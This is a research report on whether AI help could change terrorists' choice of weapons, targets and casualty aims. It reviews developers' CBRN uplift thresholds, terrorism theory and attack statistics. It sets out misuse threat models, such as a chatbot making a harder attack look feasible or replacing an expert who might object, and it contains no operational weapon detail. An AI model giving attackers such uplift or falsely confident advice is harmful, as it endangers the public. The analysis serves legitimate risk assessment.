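# Whether AI assistance changes attackers' choice of weapons, targets and casualty ambitions

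## What the question is and why threat assessments tend to miss it

Uplift is how much AI improves what a person can do, compared with other available means such as web search. AI developers, governments and outside researchers use the word mostly when they assess misuse. They ask whether, and how much, a chatbot or an AI agent would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

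Most terrorists use firearms, explosives, knives, vehicles or fire. CBRN attacks are rare, and few attackers try to kill very large numbers of people. Some may lack the skill for a more difficult attack, while others may not want to attempt one. If AI supplies the skill, people who never considered a more difficult attack might begin to, or they might carry on as before. Most threat assessments cover only how much a model helps with a given weapon, which isn't enough to determine whether attackers' choices would change.

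### How developers describe the attacker

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, where they describe the model capabilities that would lead them to add further safeguards. For weapons, they define these capabilities as being able to help a certain kind of person.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper one covers models that could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs with novel weapons, by standing in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

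OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for models that meaningfully help "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach, and it has since applied the framework's thresholds in a notice about a model's cyber capabilities.

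Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a threshold for models that give "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in reference scenarios to result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

The companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. But in each case the assessor starts with a person of a certain skill or budget, gives that person a weapon to pursue and a scale of harm to reach, and asks whether the model makes success more likely. This is a fixed-intent profile, which sets the attacker's aims, weapon and scale in advance and lets AI change only the chance of success.

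*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the assumption that the user supplies the harmful objective and AI changes what the user can accomplish. The paper treats a person's effective capability as a function of the person's unaided capability, the AI's capability, and whatever outside access the two have together. The function doesn't include the person's objective or any way for AI to change it.

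*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller example. It tries to turn the three companies' wording into one common standard. For biological weapons, it starts with a list of scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a weapon. The scenarios range from a novice with basic scientific training using a known agent, through an expert team using an enhanced or novel one, to a state programme. The target is always the civilian population, because that is the usual framing of biological risk. The paper then breaks the attack into six stages and considers how likely the actor is to complete them. The first stage includes choosing an agent, but only as a task the actor may do well or badly. None of the scenarios has an actor choosing between a biological weapon and a gun. The paper defines risk as the number of attacks times the chance of success times the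 harm per success, but for biology it develops only the chance of success.

The habit extends beyond American companies. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates the source of a threat from the capability that enables it, and justifies one of its biology tests on the grounds that AI could lower technical barriers for people already trying to develop a weapon.

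There are sensible reasons to treat attackers' intent as fixed. A company can test how much its model helps a novice with a laboratory task, but it has no test for how the model changes a stranger's ambitions, and OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured. Treating intent as fixed can also look cautious, because it assumes that somebody wants the worst weapon. And it is enough for some decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. They could decide this without knowing how many such novices exist, but anyone estimating how many attacks will follow, or of what kind, needs to know that number and whether it changes once the help is available.

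### Five effects of AI help

AI help could change an attack, or the decision to attack, in five different ways.

| Effect | What happens | Example | Does a fixed-intent profile register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better execution | The attacker carries out the same kind of attack more effectively | A group that has settled on arson organises it with fewer mistakes | Yes |
| Substitution | The attacker picks a different weapon or target because it now seems feasible | A man planning a stabbing turns to poison, with the same few victims in mind | No |
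| Escalation | The attacker comes to want more deaths than before | A former employee who meant to kill one manager decides to kill everyone in the office | No |
| Unblocking | Lack of skill no longer stops someone who already wanted a harder attack | A cult that has wanted a biological weapon for years, with nobody able to make one, starts work | Only if it counts people with unmet ambitions |
| Entry | Someone who would not have attacked at all now tries | A person with a grievance, who had thought any attack impossible, begins to plan one | No |

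Substitution and escalation can occur together. An attacker who gives up a knife for a biological weapon may also have come to want more deaths. But the former employee in the table could escalate without changing weapons, and the man who turns to poison could substitute without wanting more victims.

Unblocking and substitution are the easiest to confuse because they can look identical from outside. In both cases, someone with a record of ordinary violence may now be trying to make a biological weapon. The two effects differ in what that person wanted beforehand. Unblocking can affect only people who already had the ambition, so if they are few, the added risk is limited however capable the models become. Substitution and escalation can affect anyone planning violence, and entry can affect people who are planning none. An assessor who counts only people who already wanted such a weapon but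 couldn't make one will estimate the risk about right if unblocking is the main effect, but could greatly underestimate it if the other effects are common.

Some assessments leave room for the missing effects, usually without separating them. OpenAI describes the risk behind its High threshold as an increase in both the likelihood and the frequency of biological or chemical terrorism. More frequent attacks might come from newcomers, from people switching weapons, or from the same few enthusiasts, who no longer give up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that deals with legal requirements, refers to "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Despite the wording, this is closer to unblocking than to entry in the table's sense, because the people in question are already malicious. Google's reviewers may consider how often people have attempted misuse when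 they judge whether safeguards suffice. This could reveal a change in attackers' choices, though only after people had begun to act on it.

The clearest exception comes from computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of actors times the number of attempts with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The paper explicitly allows that AI may encourage new actors to attempt attacks, which is entry. It also considers "target uplift", a form of substitution in which a criminal who used to attack small victims moves on to larger and richer ones, but it offers no simple equation for this.

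### Feasibility, unusual weapons and large death tolls

An attacker choosing between plans has to rely on perceived feasibility, meaning how likely each plan seems to succeed. Uplift tests measure only how likely a plan actually is to succeed, which can be different.

Uplift and an attacker's choices can change independently. Suppose a chatbot gives someone confident but wrong advice about a weapon. The person's real chance of success hasn't changed, and a trial that scored finished work would find no uplift, yet the person may have switched plans because of the advice. Conversely, a model could provide real help with a difficult weapon, but the attacker's choice would stay the same if they never asked or didn't believe the answer.

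A change in an attacker's choices does not necessarily make the attack deadlier. Someone who abandons a workable plan with a knife for an unworkable one with a pathogen may hurt nobody. In *Foundational Datasets*, Markus Binder (2025) of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that officials might conceivably prefer not to push plotters away from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and back towards conventional ones, given the relative chances of detection and success.

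It is also easy to confuse wanting an unusual weapon with wanting to kill many people. The term CBRN describes what a weapon is made of or how it does its damage, so it covers a poisoned drink as well as a nuclear bomb. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure very many people with any weapon, including a truck.

In START's database of CBRN events, most of them ideologically motivated, CBRN weapons are only loosely linked to high death tolls. The database holds 284 attacks and attempted attacks between 1990 and 2024. The CBRN material itself is confirmed to have killed people in 65 of them, and the confirmed deaths total 546, fewer than two per attack. The true figures are probably higher, since Binder could not find enough public information to count the dead in 28 of the attacks. Death tolls also don't prove what attackers intended. Some of these attackers may have hoped to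 kill far more people, and in a smaller set of purely criminal cases, Binder found that large numbers of casualties sometimes resulted from ignorance or indifference rather than intent.

There is no agreed threshold for "mass" casualties. Anterola and colleagues cite laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's Governance Framework also uses more than 50 deaths, but its Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. All these figures describe outcomes. An attacker who hopes to kill 60 people is aiming above California's threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's, so a finding that attackers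 have or have not become more ambitious means little without the threshold.

### What a change of choice would look like

To show that AI help changed an attacker's plan, an investigator would need evidence that the plan was different before the help, and would have to rule out better explanations for the change.

The first item is the most likely to be missing. A chat log that opens with questions about poison shows that somebody was interested in poison that day, but not whether the interest was a week or ten years old, so an investigator can't use it to tell substitution from unblocking. Diaries, messages to friends, purchases or an earlier abandoned attempt might show how old the interest was. For escalation, the investigator would want some sign of how many deaths the attacker had in mind at each point. Entry is even harder to establish, because the "plan before" is the absence of a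 plan and the claim is that this person would otherwise have done nothing.

Changes of plan sometimes leave traces. START's records include 32 CBRN plots that the plotters gave up, and in 12 of them a conventional plot is known to have followed. A couple in Britain in 2016 first planned an attack with a poison and then turned to a bomb. A cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped an early idea for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to a chemical plan before police stopped it. The weapon listed in a profile of any of these plotters would have depended on when the profile was written.

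In the 12 cases, plotters moved from unusual weapons to familiar ones, the opposite of the shift that worries AI developers. The cases fit the idea that difficulty pushes people towards what they can manage, but they do not establish it, because Binder's data do not show why each plot was abandoned. The Sydney cell shows why the third requirement is hard to meet. Its members took direction from a controller in Syria and returned to a chemical plan under that direction, so a change of orders may explain the return as much as any judgement about feasibility. With AI, the rival explanations would include a new accomplice, a lost supplier, fear of arrest, or propaganda that recommends a particular method. Binder suspects, but cannot show, that a significant number of successful conventional attackers also looked into CBRN weapons first, and recommends research on how terrorists choose weapons.

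If an attacker uses a chatbot throughout but keeps to the original weapon, target and scale, that is evidence against the idea that AI assistance changes these choices. The evidence is weaker if the chatbot gave no help with anything harder, because a harder attack may never have seemed feasible, and the case doesn't show whether the attacker would have chosen one that did.

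## Theories of how attackers choose weapons, targets and scale

Attackers rarely leave a record of the options they rejected, so much of what researchers believe about their choices comes from theory. Most of this work is about what makes a weapon attractive, and a smaller part is about why violent groups do less harm than they could.

### What a tool appears to offer

The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment allows an animal or a person to do. Stairs, for example, allow anyone with long enough legs to climb. Designers used the idea to explain why some objects are easy to use, and terrorism researchers later borrowed it to explain how attackers find violent uses for things made for other purposes.

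Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, distinguished the actions an object allows from the information people have about those actions. An affordance is perceptible if it exists and people can tell that it does. It is hidden if it exists but there is no sign of it, as with a pit under brushwood. It is false if the signs suggest an action that is impossible, as when a door has a pull handle but is locked.

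Affordances also depend on the user, so an attack may be feasible for a trained chemist but not for a novice. A chatbot could reveal a hidden affordance by telling someone that an attack they had thought impossible is within their reach, even if it adds nothing to their skill. It could also create a false affordance by overstating their chances of success, and a discouraging answer might leave a real affordance hidden.

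Some affordances become apparent only after a person has acted on an earlier one. In Gaver's example, people can see that a door handle is for gripping, but they have to press it to learn that it turns. Someone planning a complicated attack may also be unable to judge the later stages before completing the earlier ones. A chatbot that answered questions about every stage in advance could make the whole plan look feasible, or hopeless, while the attacker was still choosing.

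Affordance theory does not predict which available actions a person will want to take. Gaver excludes culture, experience and intentions from the definition of an affordance, and treats them as influences on which affordances a person notices. Researchers have instead used lists of criteria to describe the qualities attackers look for.

### What makes a weapon attractive

The criminologists Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke treat terrorism as a form of crime and look for ways to reduce the opportunities for it. Their *Policing Terrorism* (2008), a manual for police chiefs from the US Department of Justice's COPS Office, lists nine qualities that terrorists seem to value in a weapon, whose initials spell MURDEROUS. The manual predates today's chatbots, so the last column below is an inference from its definitions.

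| Criterion | Meaning | Could AI advice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose | Suits several kinds of attack | Barely |
| Undetectable | Easy to conceal | Barely |
| Removable | One or two people can carry it | Barely |
| Destructive | Can kill many people quickly | Barely, for a given weapon |
| Enjoyable | Exciting to use | Barely |
| Reliable | Works when needed, and is familiar | Partly |
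| Obtainable | Easy to buy, steal or make | Partly |
| Uncomplicated | Needs little training | Yes |
| Safe | Unlikely to injure the user | A little |

Advice helps attackers most when they lack knowledge. Newman and Clarke expect terrorists to avoid weapons that demand expertise, because attacks with them often fail. Attackers who fired a rocket-propelled grenade at an El Al airliner, for example, hit a Yugoslav plane instead. AI might reduce the training a weapon requires. It might also help someone who has the materials for a weapon but doesn't know how to make it, though it would do much less for someone who can't get the materials. Attackers judge a weapon's reliability partly by experience, since people trust weapons they already know. A chatbot can't supply that experience, but a confident answer could make an untried weapon seem dependable.

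CBRN weapons meet few of the nine criteria, and AI could remove only some of the objections that Newman and Clarke raise in the COPS Office manual. The weapons are hard to get and complicated to make and use, though better advice might change that. They are also unpredictable, can harm the attackers and their sympathisers, and may reduce support for the group. Some groups have no reason to cause destruction on such a scale. Radical environmentalists, for example, pick narrow targets that suit their political programme, and hostage-takers want concessions.

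Newman and Clarke think that perhaps the most important factors in terrorists' choice of target are how close it is to their base and how easily they can get to it. They add that a target's vulnerability ultimately depends on how secure the attackers believe it is, and that any well-protected target becomes a soft one if an attacker finds a tool to overcome the protection. AI could therefore change the choice of target as well as weapon, by providing such a tool or by convincing an attacker that one exists.

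The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) is a history of how new technologies reach violent individuals and groups. Her account is known as lethal empowerment theory. According to a review from Air University Press, the technologies that matter are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. They needn't be better than what governments have, because they matter for mobilising people and extending their reach. A reviewer for the American Physical Society quotes a similar list from the book that also includes being effective and having several uses.

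Cronin separates open technological revolutions, in which the public can easily get the technology, from closed ones, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access. Small Wars Journal gives nuclear weapons as an example of a closed revolution. Chatbots are an open technology in this sense, but because they are not weapons, they affect the choice of weapon only if they make another technology more accessible or easier to use. They might spread knowledge of a restricted technology while governments continued to control the materials.

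Dynamite is one of Cronin's main examples. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, which suggests that availability influenced where attacks happened. But factories and political violence may both have clustered around industrial cities, and the figure doesn't show whether, without dynamite, the bombers would have used a different weapon or not attacked at all.

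Nobody has validated either list empirically. Newman and Clarke admit in the COPS Office manual that they arrived at theirs by "trying to think like terrorists", and that research could refine it. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed studies from 2006 to 2016 and found much support for the general approach, but also problems with data and methods that prevented a full evaluation of MURDEROUS. For her book, Cronin and a team of graduate assistants compiled two databases of innovation in terrorism and political violence, according to Small Wars Journal. Records of what attackers adopted can't show on their own why they did not choose the alternatives. The APS reviewer thought Cronin had not made a strong case that terrorists could carry out the high-technology attacks she warns about.

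The criteria also have no weights. A truck bomb is more destructive than a knife but also more complicated, and neither list gives the amount of extra destruction that would make up for the extra complexity. Without weights, we can't predict what an attacker would do if AI improved two or three of the criteria and left the others unchanged.

### Lasting taste or response to difficulty

Some terrorism scholars expect AI to change little about how terrorists attack. They point out that terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but have mostly attacked with weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. When terrorists innovate, they usually find new uses for ordinary objects and rarely use cutting-edge science. While politicians in the 2000s warned of CBRN attacks and devastating cyberattacks, terrorists were learning how effective knives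 and vehicles could be. On this view, AI will make propaganda and research on targets more efficient but is unlikely to transform the attacks themselves.

Attackers have mostly chosen simple weapons, but the implications for AI depend on why. If they have a lasting taste for these weapons, because they enjoy using them or because their movement admires a particular style of attack, making other weapons easier to make and use would have little effect. If they chose them because harder weapons usually fail, the preference should weaken as the difficulty falls. Scholars who expect little change often attribute the rarity of CBRN attacks to the difficulty of making and using the weapons, but that explanation is a reason to worry about anything that reduces the difficulty.

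Attackers' preference for cheap, easy weapons looks more like a response to difficulty than a taste, since few people want a weapon to be easy for its own sake. The cases in the COPS Office manual are less clear. Manufacturers have produced an estimated 700,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles since the 1970s, and by some estimates the older ones cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Yet as of 2008, Newman and Clarke knew of none that terrorists had used against a US airliner. Low prices and a ready supply were evidently not enough, perhaps because attackers have a taste for guns and bombs. But the missiles also take skill to use, so the case doesn't show whether taste or difficulty was the reason.

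The attacks on the World Trade Center are hard to explain if attackers always prefer simple methods. After a truck bomb failed to destroy the towers, terrorists returned to the same target with a more ambitious method. Newman and Clarke can only guess why they didn't choose something easier, but suggest that the towers had an almost unique symbolic value and that the plotters had already put a lot of work into studying them. These attackers seem to have chosen the target first and then a weapon to suit it.

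Newman and Clarke also use the history of hijacking to argue that attackers who meet an obstacle don't necessarily switch to another kind of attack. In the early 1970s, airports introduced passenger screening, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers. US hijackings fell from an average of 27 a year in 1971–72 to 9.4 a year in 1973–85. Aircraft bombings worldwide also fell, from 4.5 to 2.3 a year, rather than rising to replace them. But many of the hijackers had wanted to get to Cuba, and a bomb would not have taken them there, so the figures are weak evidence about attackers whose aim is to kill.

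Difficulty probably explains a good deal of attackers' preference for simple weapons, but these cases are too few to show how much. Statistical studies of weapon choice can test this more broadly. Al-Qaeda's pursuit of chemical and biological weapons shows that a group known for conventional attacks may still want weapons that are harder to acquire.

### A worked example

If attackers respond to difficulty, their response will depend on more than how much AI improves their chances with the harder weapon. Suppose an attacker scores each plan by multiplying its chance of success by the value they place on success, then subtracting a penalty for the money, effort and risk involved, and picks the plan with the higher score. As an illustration, a simple attack has a 0.6 chance of success, a value of 10 and a penalty of 1. A hard attack has a 0.02 chance of success, a value of 100 because it would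 kill many more people, and a penalty of 4. The attacker would pick the simple attack, which scores 5, over the hard one, which scores −2.

| Situation | Simple attack | Hard attack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.02 × 100 − 4 = −2 | Simple |
| AI helps only with the hard attack | 5 | 0.10 × 100 − 4 = 6 | Hard |
| AI helps with both | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 6 | Simple |
| AI helps only with the hard attack, but extra deaths are worth nothing | 5 | 0.10 × 10 − 4 = −3 | Simple |
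| The attacker wrongly believes AI has raised the hard attack's chance to 0.10 | 5 | Believed: 6; actual: −2 | Hard |

The attacker prefers the hard attack once its chance of success passes 0.09, the point at which it nets 5. Quadrupling that chance from 0.02 to 0.08 would leave the plan unchanged, but a further small increase to 0.10 would change it. If AI also improves the simple attack, the threshold rises to 0.11. Testing only how much a model helps with CBRN weapons couldn't show whether an attacker would switch, because that also depends on how much it helps with a conventional attack.

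Lower costs would have little effect in this example because the hard attack, with a 0.02 chance of success, would net only 2 on average even if it cost nothing.

An attacker who does not value extra deaths has almost no reason to switch to the hard attack. Its chance of success would have to exceed 0.9, and the attacker would then choose it for its reliability. If AI has also raised the simple attack's chance of success to 0.8, the attacker would prefer the simple attack even if the hard one were certain to succeed.

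If the attacker's belief is false, they abandon a plan with a 60% chance of success for one with a 2% chance. If the worth of each attack is proportional to the number of deaths, expected deaths then fall by two-thirds. If the second plan really has a 10% chance of success, expected deaths rise by two-thirds, and the attacker attempts a very deadly attack that they would not otherwise have tried. The attacker's choice alone would not show which case had occurred.

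Real attackers may not calculate like this, and many will dislike failure in itself. If failure carried an additional penalty of 5, for humiliation or a life wasted in prison, the simple attack would net 3 and the hard attack only 1.5 at a 0.10 chance of success, so the attacker would stay with the simple attack. A strong dislike of failure could therefore produce the observed preference for reliable weapons even if attackers did not care about the weapons themselves. They would then switch only if AI made the hard attack much more likely to work.

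The example also leaves out escalation, because the attacker valued the larger attack at 100 from the start. Escalation would require that value to change, and better odds don't explain why it would.

### Why attackers hold back

Many attackers would not place a high value on a larger attack. Few violent groups do as much harm as they could, and in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018) examined how members themselves limit a group's violence. They studied British jihadis and the wider jihadi movement, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. In each, they looked for occasions when members warned against greater violence, tried to prevent it or punished those responsible. They call these practices "internal brakes", to distinguish them from outside constraints such as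 policing.

Fear of reprisal was among the most common restraints on violence in all three movements. Members warned that greater violence would provoke opponents or the state, or lead to arrests. Fear of losing supporters was also common, especially among jihadis. Veterans of the Algerian civil war told colleagues that excessive violence would turn the public against them.

Other restraints are moral, or depend on how members see themselves. In 2013 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the leader of al-Qaeda, issued guidelines that told fighters not to attack certain categories of people except under specific conditions. Busher and colleagues also cite research on white nationalists in the United States, some of whom rejected mass-casualty attacks because they saw themselves as normal people and such attacks as "sociopathic". Even a person with a plan and a weapon may draw back. In 1984 Kerry Noble,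 a leading member of an American extremist group, was about to bomb a church in Kansas City, but he abandoned the attack after he looked around and came to see the people there as no different from himself.

These findings show that brakes exist, but Busher and colleagues did not try to measure how common or effective each one was. Many of their examples come from after an attack that other members thought had gone too far, when condemning it might also have been a way to protect the group's reputation.

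Fear of reprisal, loss of support and moral limits reduce what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, so AI could raise the chance of success without overcoming these restraints. In the example above, suppose the expected backlash takes 60 off the value of the hard attack. The hard attack then nets 0 at a 0.10 chance of success, so the attacker stays with the simple one. If a massacre would do the cause more harm than good, its value is negative, and a higher chance of success makes it less attractive.

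Of the restraints on violent escalation, AI could most directly weaken those that depend on a group's lack of capability. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, describe how early restraint can leave a group without the means for greater violence later. Animal liberation activists, for example, did not stockpile weapons or high explosives even as the authorities restricted legal protest, and not having them made a turn to lethal force less likely. AI might supply some of the missing skill without years of preparation. That would matter to a group that had always wanted to use more violence, but many groups lacked the skill because they had never wanted to use it.

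AI assistance has a less certain effect on fear of reprisal. Attackers who think a chatbot is less likely than an accomplice to expose them may worry less about arrest while planning, though they may be wrong. But the state would respond just as severely to a large attack whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

AI might also take away an excuse for holding back. People in violent groups are often under pressure to join in, and Busher and colleagues argue that some brakes work by letting them hold back without losing face, for example by appealing to discipline or mercy, or claiming that the time isn't right. Members could also say they don't know how to carry out an attack, but that excuse would weaken if AI made the attack look feasible. Some groups' rules also allow greater violence once certain conditions are met. Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadi movement, had avoided direct involvement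 in terrorism, but embraced greater violence after Islamic State declared a caliphate, which activists said provided the necessary religious authority. A group that had postponed a large attack until it had the means might similarly treat AI help as a signal to begin. These effects of AI are speculative, since the three case studies end before chatbots became widely available.

More generally, AI could reduce an attacker's contact with people who might object. After an arson attack on a pub that endangered bystanders, an animal liberation supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to activists on trial, and no similar attacks followed. In an online group of British Islamic State supporters, members recoiled at the killing of the aid worker Alan Henning, and later discussions of targets concentrated on police and soldiers. An attacker who gets technical help from a chatbot may not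 need to recruit an expert, and so may never hear the expert's doubts. People who already plan alone would lose fewer such objections, and a chatbot that refused or argued back might replace some of them.

Greater capability doesn't always reduce restraint. Busher and colleagues point out that a group that learns to attack its intended targets more precisely may kill fewer people it regards as illegitimate targets. For such a group, better planning with AI could reduce deaths even while making each attack more likely to succeed.

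## What incident records show about weapons and casualties

Databases of past attacks are the main evidence on what attackers actually choose. They contain much less about the reasons.

### How often attackers use each weapon

Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021), in *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, analysed 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 in START's Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks by non-state groups and individuals around the world. Attackers used explosives in 49% of them and firearms in 27%. The average attack killed 2.14 people and injured 3.22. The standard deviation for deaths was 10.2, nearly five times the average, which suggests that a few very deadly attacks pull the average up.

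CBRN attacks are a tiny share of the total. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) counts 433 CBRN incidents among the 181,691 in the same database from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24%. Tin and colleagues, who left out ambiguous cases, put the share at 0.2%. Chemical attacks injured about 50 people on average and biological attacks about 29, far more than attacks in general. But with so few cases, the average can be distorted by a single event, such as the 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon that sickened 751 people.

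In START's separate CBRN database, 83.5% of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks since 1990 involved chemicals and only 28 involved biological agents, according to Binder. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin (a poison produced by a living thing) rather than an infectious agent. CBRN cases, including plots that never reached an attack, have generally become rarer since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. The data run only to June 2024 and some cases come to light late, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots.

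Low death tolls partly reflect what attackers want. START researchers found that, on average, 40.2% of terrorist attacks with firearms in the United States between 1970 and 2014 killed someone, compared with 4.3% of attacks without firearms. They point out that arsonists and bombers may mean only to damage property.

The pattern in Europe is similar, though knives are more common. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), member states reported 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, 7 arson attacks and 5 shootings. The 22 completed attacks killed six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22, and nine of them used a blade. Left-wing and anarchist attackers, who mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, carried out 11 of the completed attacks and injured nobody. For 2024, member states reported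 58 attacks, and the 34 that were completed killed five people.

Records of completed attacks may understate how complicated attackers' plans are, because complicated plans give the authorities more chances to notice. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives to attack a public figure were detected because of their internet searches. But most failed plots also seem to involve simple methods. According to RFE/RL's *Leaked EU Report Warns Of Rising Terror Risk*, an EU assessment found that both Islamist plots and attacks mostly involve blades, blunt objects, firearms, vehicles and improvised bombs.

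### Why groups choose different weapons

Groups differ a good deal in the weapons they use. For *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) randomly sampled 5,000 attacks between 1980 and 2005 from a terrorism database at RAND, an American research institute. They used the description of each attack to code its weapon, its target and what the attackers seemed to want. Explosives and firearms were the most common weapons, as in the Global Terrorism Database. Only 16 attacks involved a chemical agent, and two involved a biological one.

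When groups attacked buildings with more advanced weapons (mortars, rockets or rocket-propelled grenades), the buildings were more often defended than undefended. The targets they attacked with ordinary bombs and hand grenades were mostly undefended. Jackson and Frelinger reason that a group has little reason to invest in an advanced weapon if it can reach a desirable target without one. If they are right, AI help with such weapons would matter most to groups that already want to hit a target they can't reach, and much less to groups content with undefended targets.

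Jackson and Frelinger compared the 50 groups with the most attacks in the sample, adding attacks from the database to bring the average to about 55 per group. Some groups, such as the Communist Combatant Cells, used only explosives, while Hizballah and al-Fatah used most of the weapon types on the list. Jackson and Frelinger suggest that groups follow one of two strategies. Some keep many kinds of weapon so that they are likely to have a suitable one, but they need enough skilled people to use them all. Others rely on a few versatile weapons, which limits the targets they can attack and makes it easier for defenders to prepare. AI could make the first strategy easier by replacing some of the expertise it requires, and groups might then use a wider range of weapons.

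Incident records don't reliably show how many people attackers hoped to kill. Jackson and Frelinger usually had to infer the aim from the result, and when in doubt, they assumed the attack had gone as planned. For example, if rockets landed at random in a neighbourhood, they assumed that the group had meant to terrorise the whole area, although it might have missed a specific target. This method can understate the attackers' ambitions and count a failed attack as a success.

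Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019), in *Choose Your Weapon*, studied why some groups prefer guns and others bombs. They expected the choice to depend on a group's goals and size. Firearms put the shooter at greater risk, so a small group that can't sustain losses should avoid them, while a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. Data on more than 350 groups broadly supported the theory, although militias and groups whose goals cross national borders did not fit it. Small groups are limited here by a shortage of recruits, which technical advice from AI would do little to relieve.

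A group's goals also predict how spectacular its attacks are. *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, a working paper by Talibova and Wayne (2017), compares 69,540 attacks by 600 groups between 1970 and 2015. Compared with groups that had limited goals, such as a change of policy, groups that wanted to overthrow the government, secede or build an empire were more likely to use what Talibova and Wayne call sensational weapons, and their attacks killed more people. The models also included measures of each group's capabilities, so the difference probably isn't just a matter of ability. But the sensational category includes ordinary explosives and incendiaries, so the result doesn't show that these groups would choose CBRN weapons if they could.

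Researchers disagree about who is most likely to pursue CBRN weapons. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, found that groups were more likely to seek the weapons if they had alliances with other groups and were based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong links to the global economy and society. Religious ideology made no significant difference. McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, used a different database and found that Islamic ideology and acting alone were among the strongest predictors. The findings may differ partly because Asal and colleagues studied organisations, while McCann included individuals.

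The result on alliances could support either explanation of why most groups don't pursue CBRN weapons. Allies might provide skills and materials that a group lacks, or they might persuade it that the weapons are worth having. AI could replace some of the technical help, but whether it could replace the persuasion is less clear.

*Breaking taboos* offers more evidence that willingness matters. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman followed 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012 and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. They interpret these attacks as a sign that a group will break accepted rules to shock people. If so, many groups avoid CBRN weapons because they don't want to break the taboo, and better technical help would not change their minds. But the study is observational, and the groups may have differed in other ways that affected both their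 attacks on cultural sites and their interest in CBRN weapons.

### Whether mass shooters want to kill more people

Records of mass shootings can show whether attacks have become deadlier without a change to an exotic weapon. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, examined 165 public shootings in the United States between 1966 and August 2019 that killed at least four victims. The average number killed rose from 6.2 before 2010 to 9.1 afterwards. The median stayed at five, so the typical shooting was no deadlier, but the worst ones became deadlier and more frequent. The share that killed eight or more victims rose from 15% to 32%.

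Lankford and Silver then looked for changes in motives and methods among the 34 shootings that killed eight or more.

| Evidence in each case | 1966–2009 (16 shootings) | 2010–August 2019 (18 shootings) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker openly sought fame or attention | 25% | 56% |
| A specific earlier attacker influenced them | 25% | 50% |
| They planned for more than a year | 38% | 50% |
| They had a strategy to increase deaths | 31% | 61% |
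| They had a semi-automatic rifle or assault weapon | 31% | 56% |
| They had more than one firearm | 81% | 78% |

They argue that more attackers now want to kill large numbers of people because it brings fame, and that these attackers plan and arm themselves to do so. They cite at least 13 plotters who said they wanted to exceed the death toll at Columbine High School in 1999. One attacker in 2016 first wrote that he had to kill at least 40 people to beat an earlier killer, then raised the figure to 50 or 60, and perhaps 150. Records rarely show one person's ambitions escalating like this, and he seems to have been competing with previous attackers rather than responding to a new weapon.

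Lankford and Silver call the evidence of rising casualty aims anecdotal, because many attackers never state how many people they hope to kill. The table covers only shootings with high death tolls, so it can't show whether ambitions rose among attackers in general. The percentages are also based on few cases, with open fame-seeking rising from four shootings to ten.

Better weapons explain only some of the increase in deaths. US rifle production rose from under one million in 1986 to more than four million in 2016, and semi-automatic rifles became easier to buy. But deaths rose even among attacks with assault weapons. Lankford and Silver think attackers seek powerful weapons because they want a high death toll. These data can't rule out that access to such weapons also encouraged some attackers to try to kill more people.

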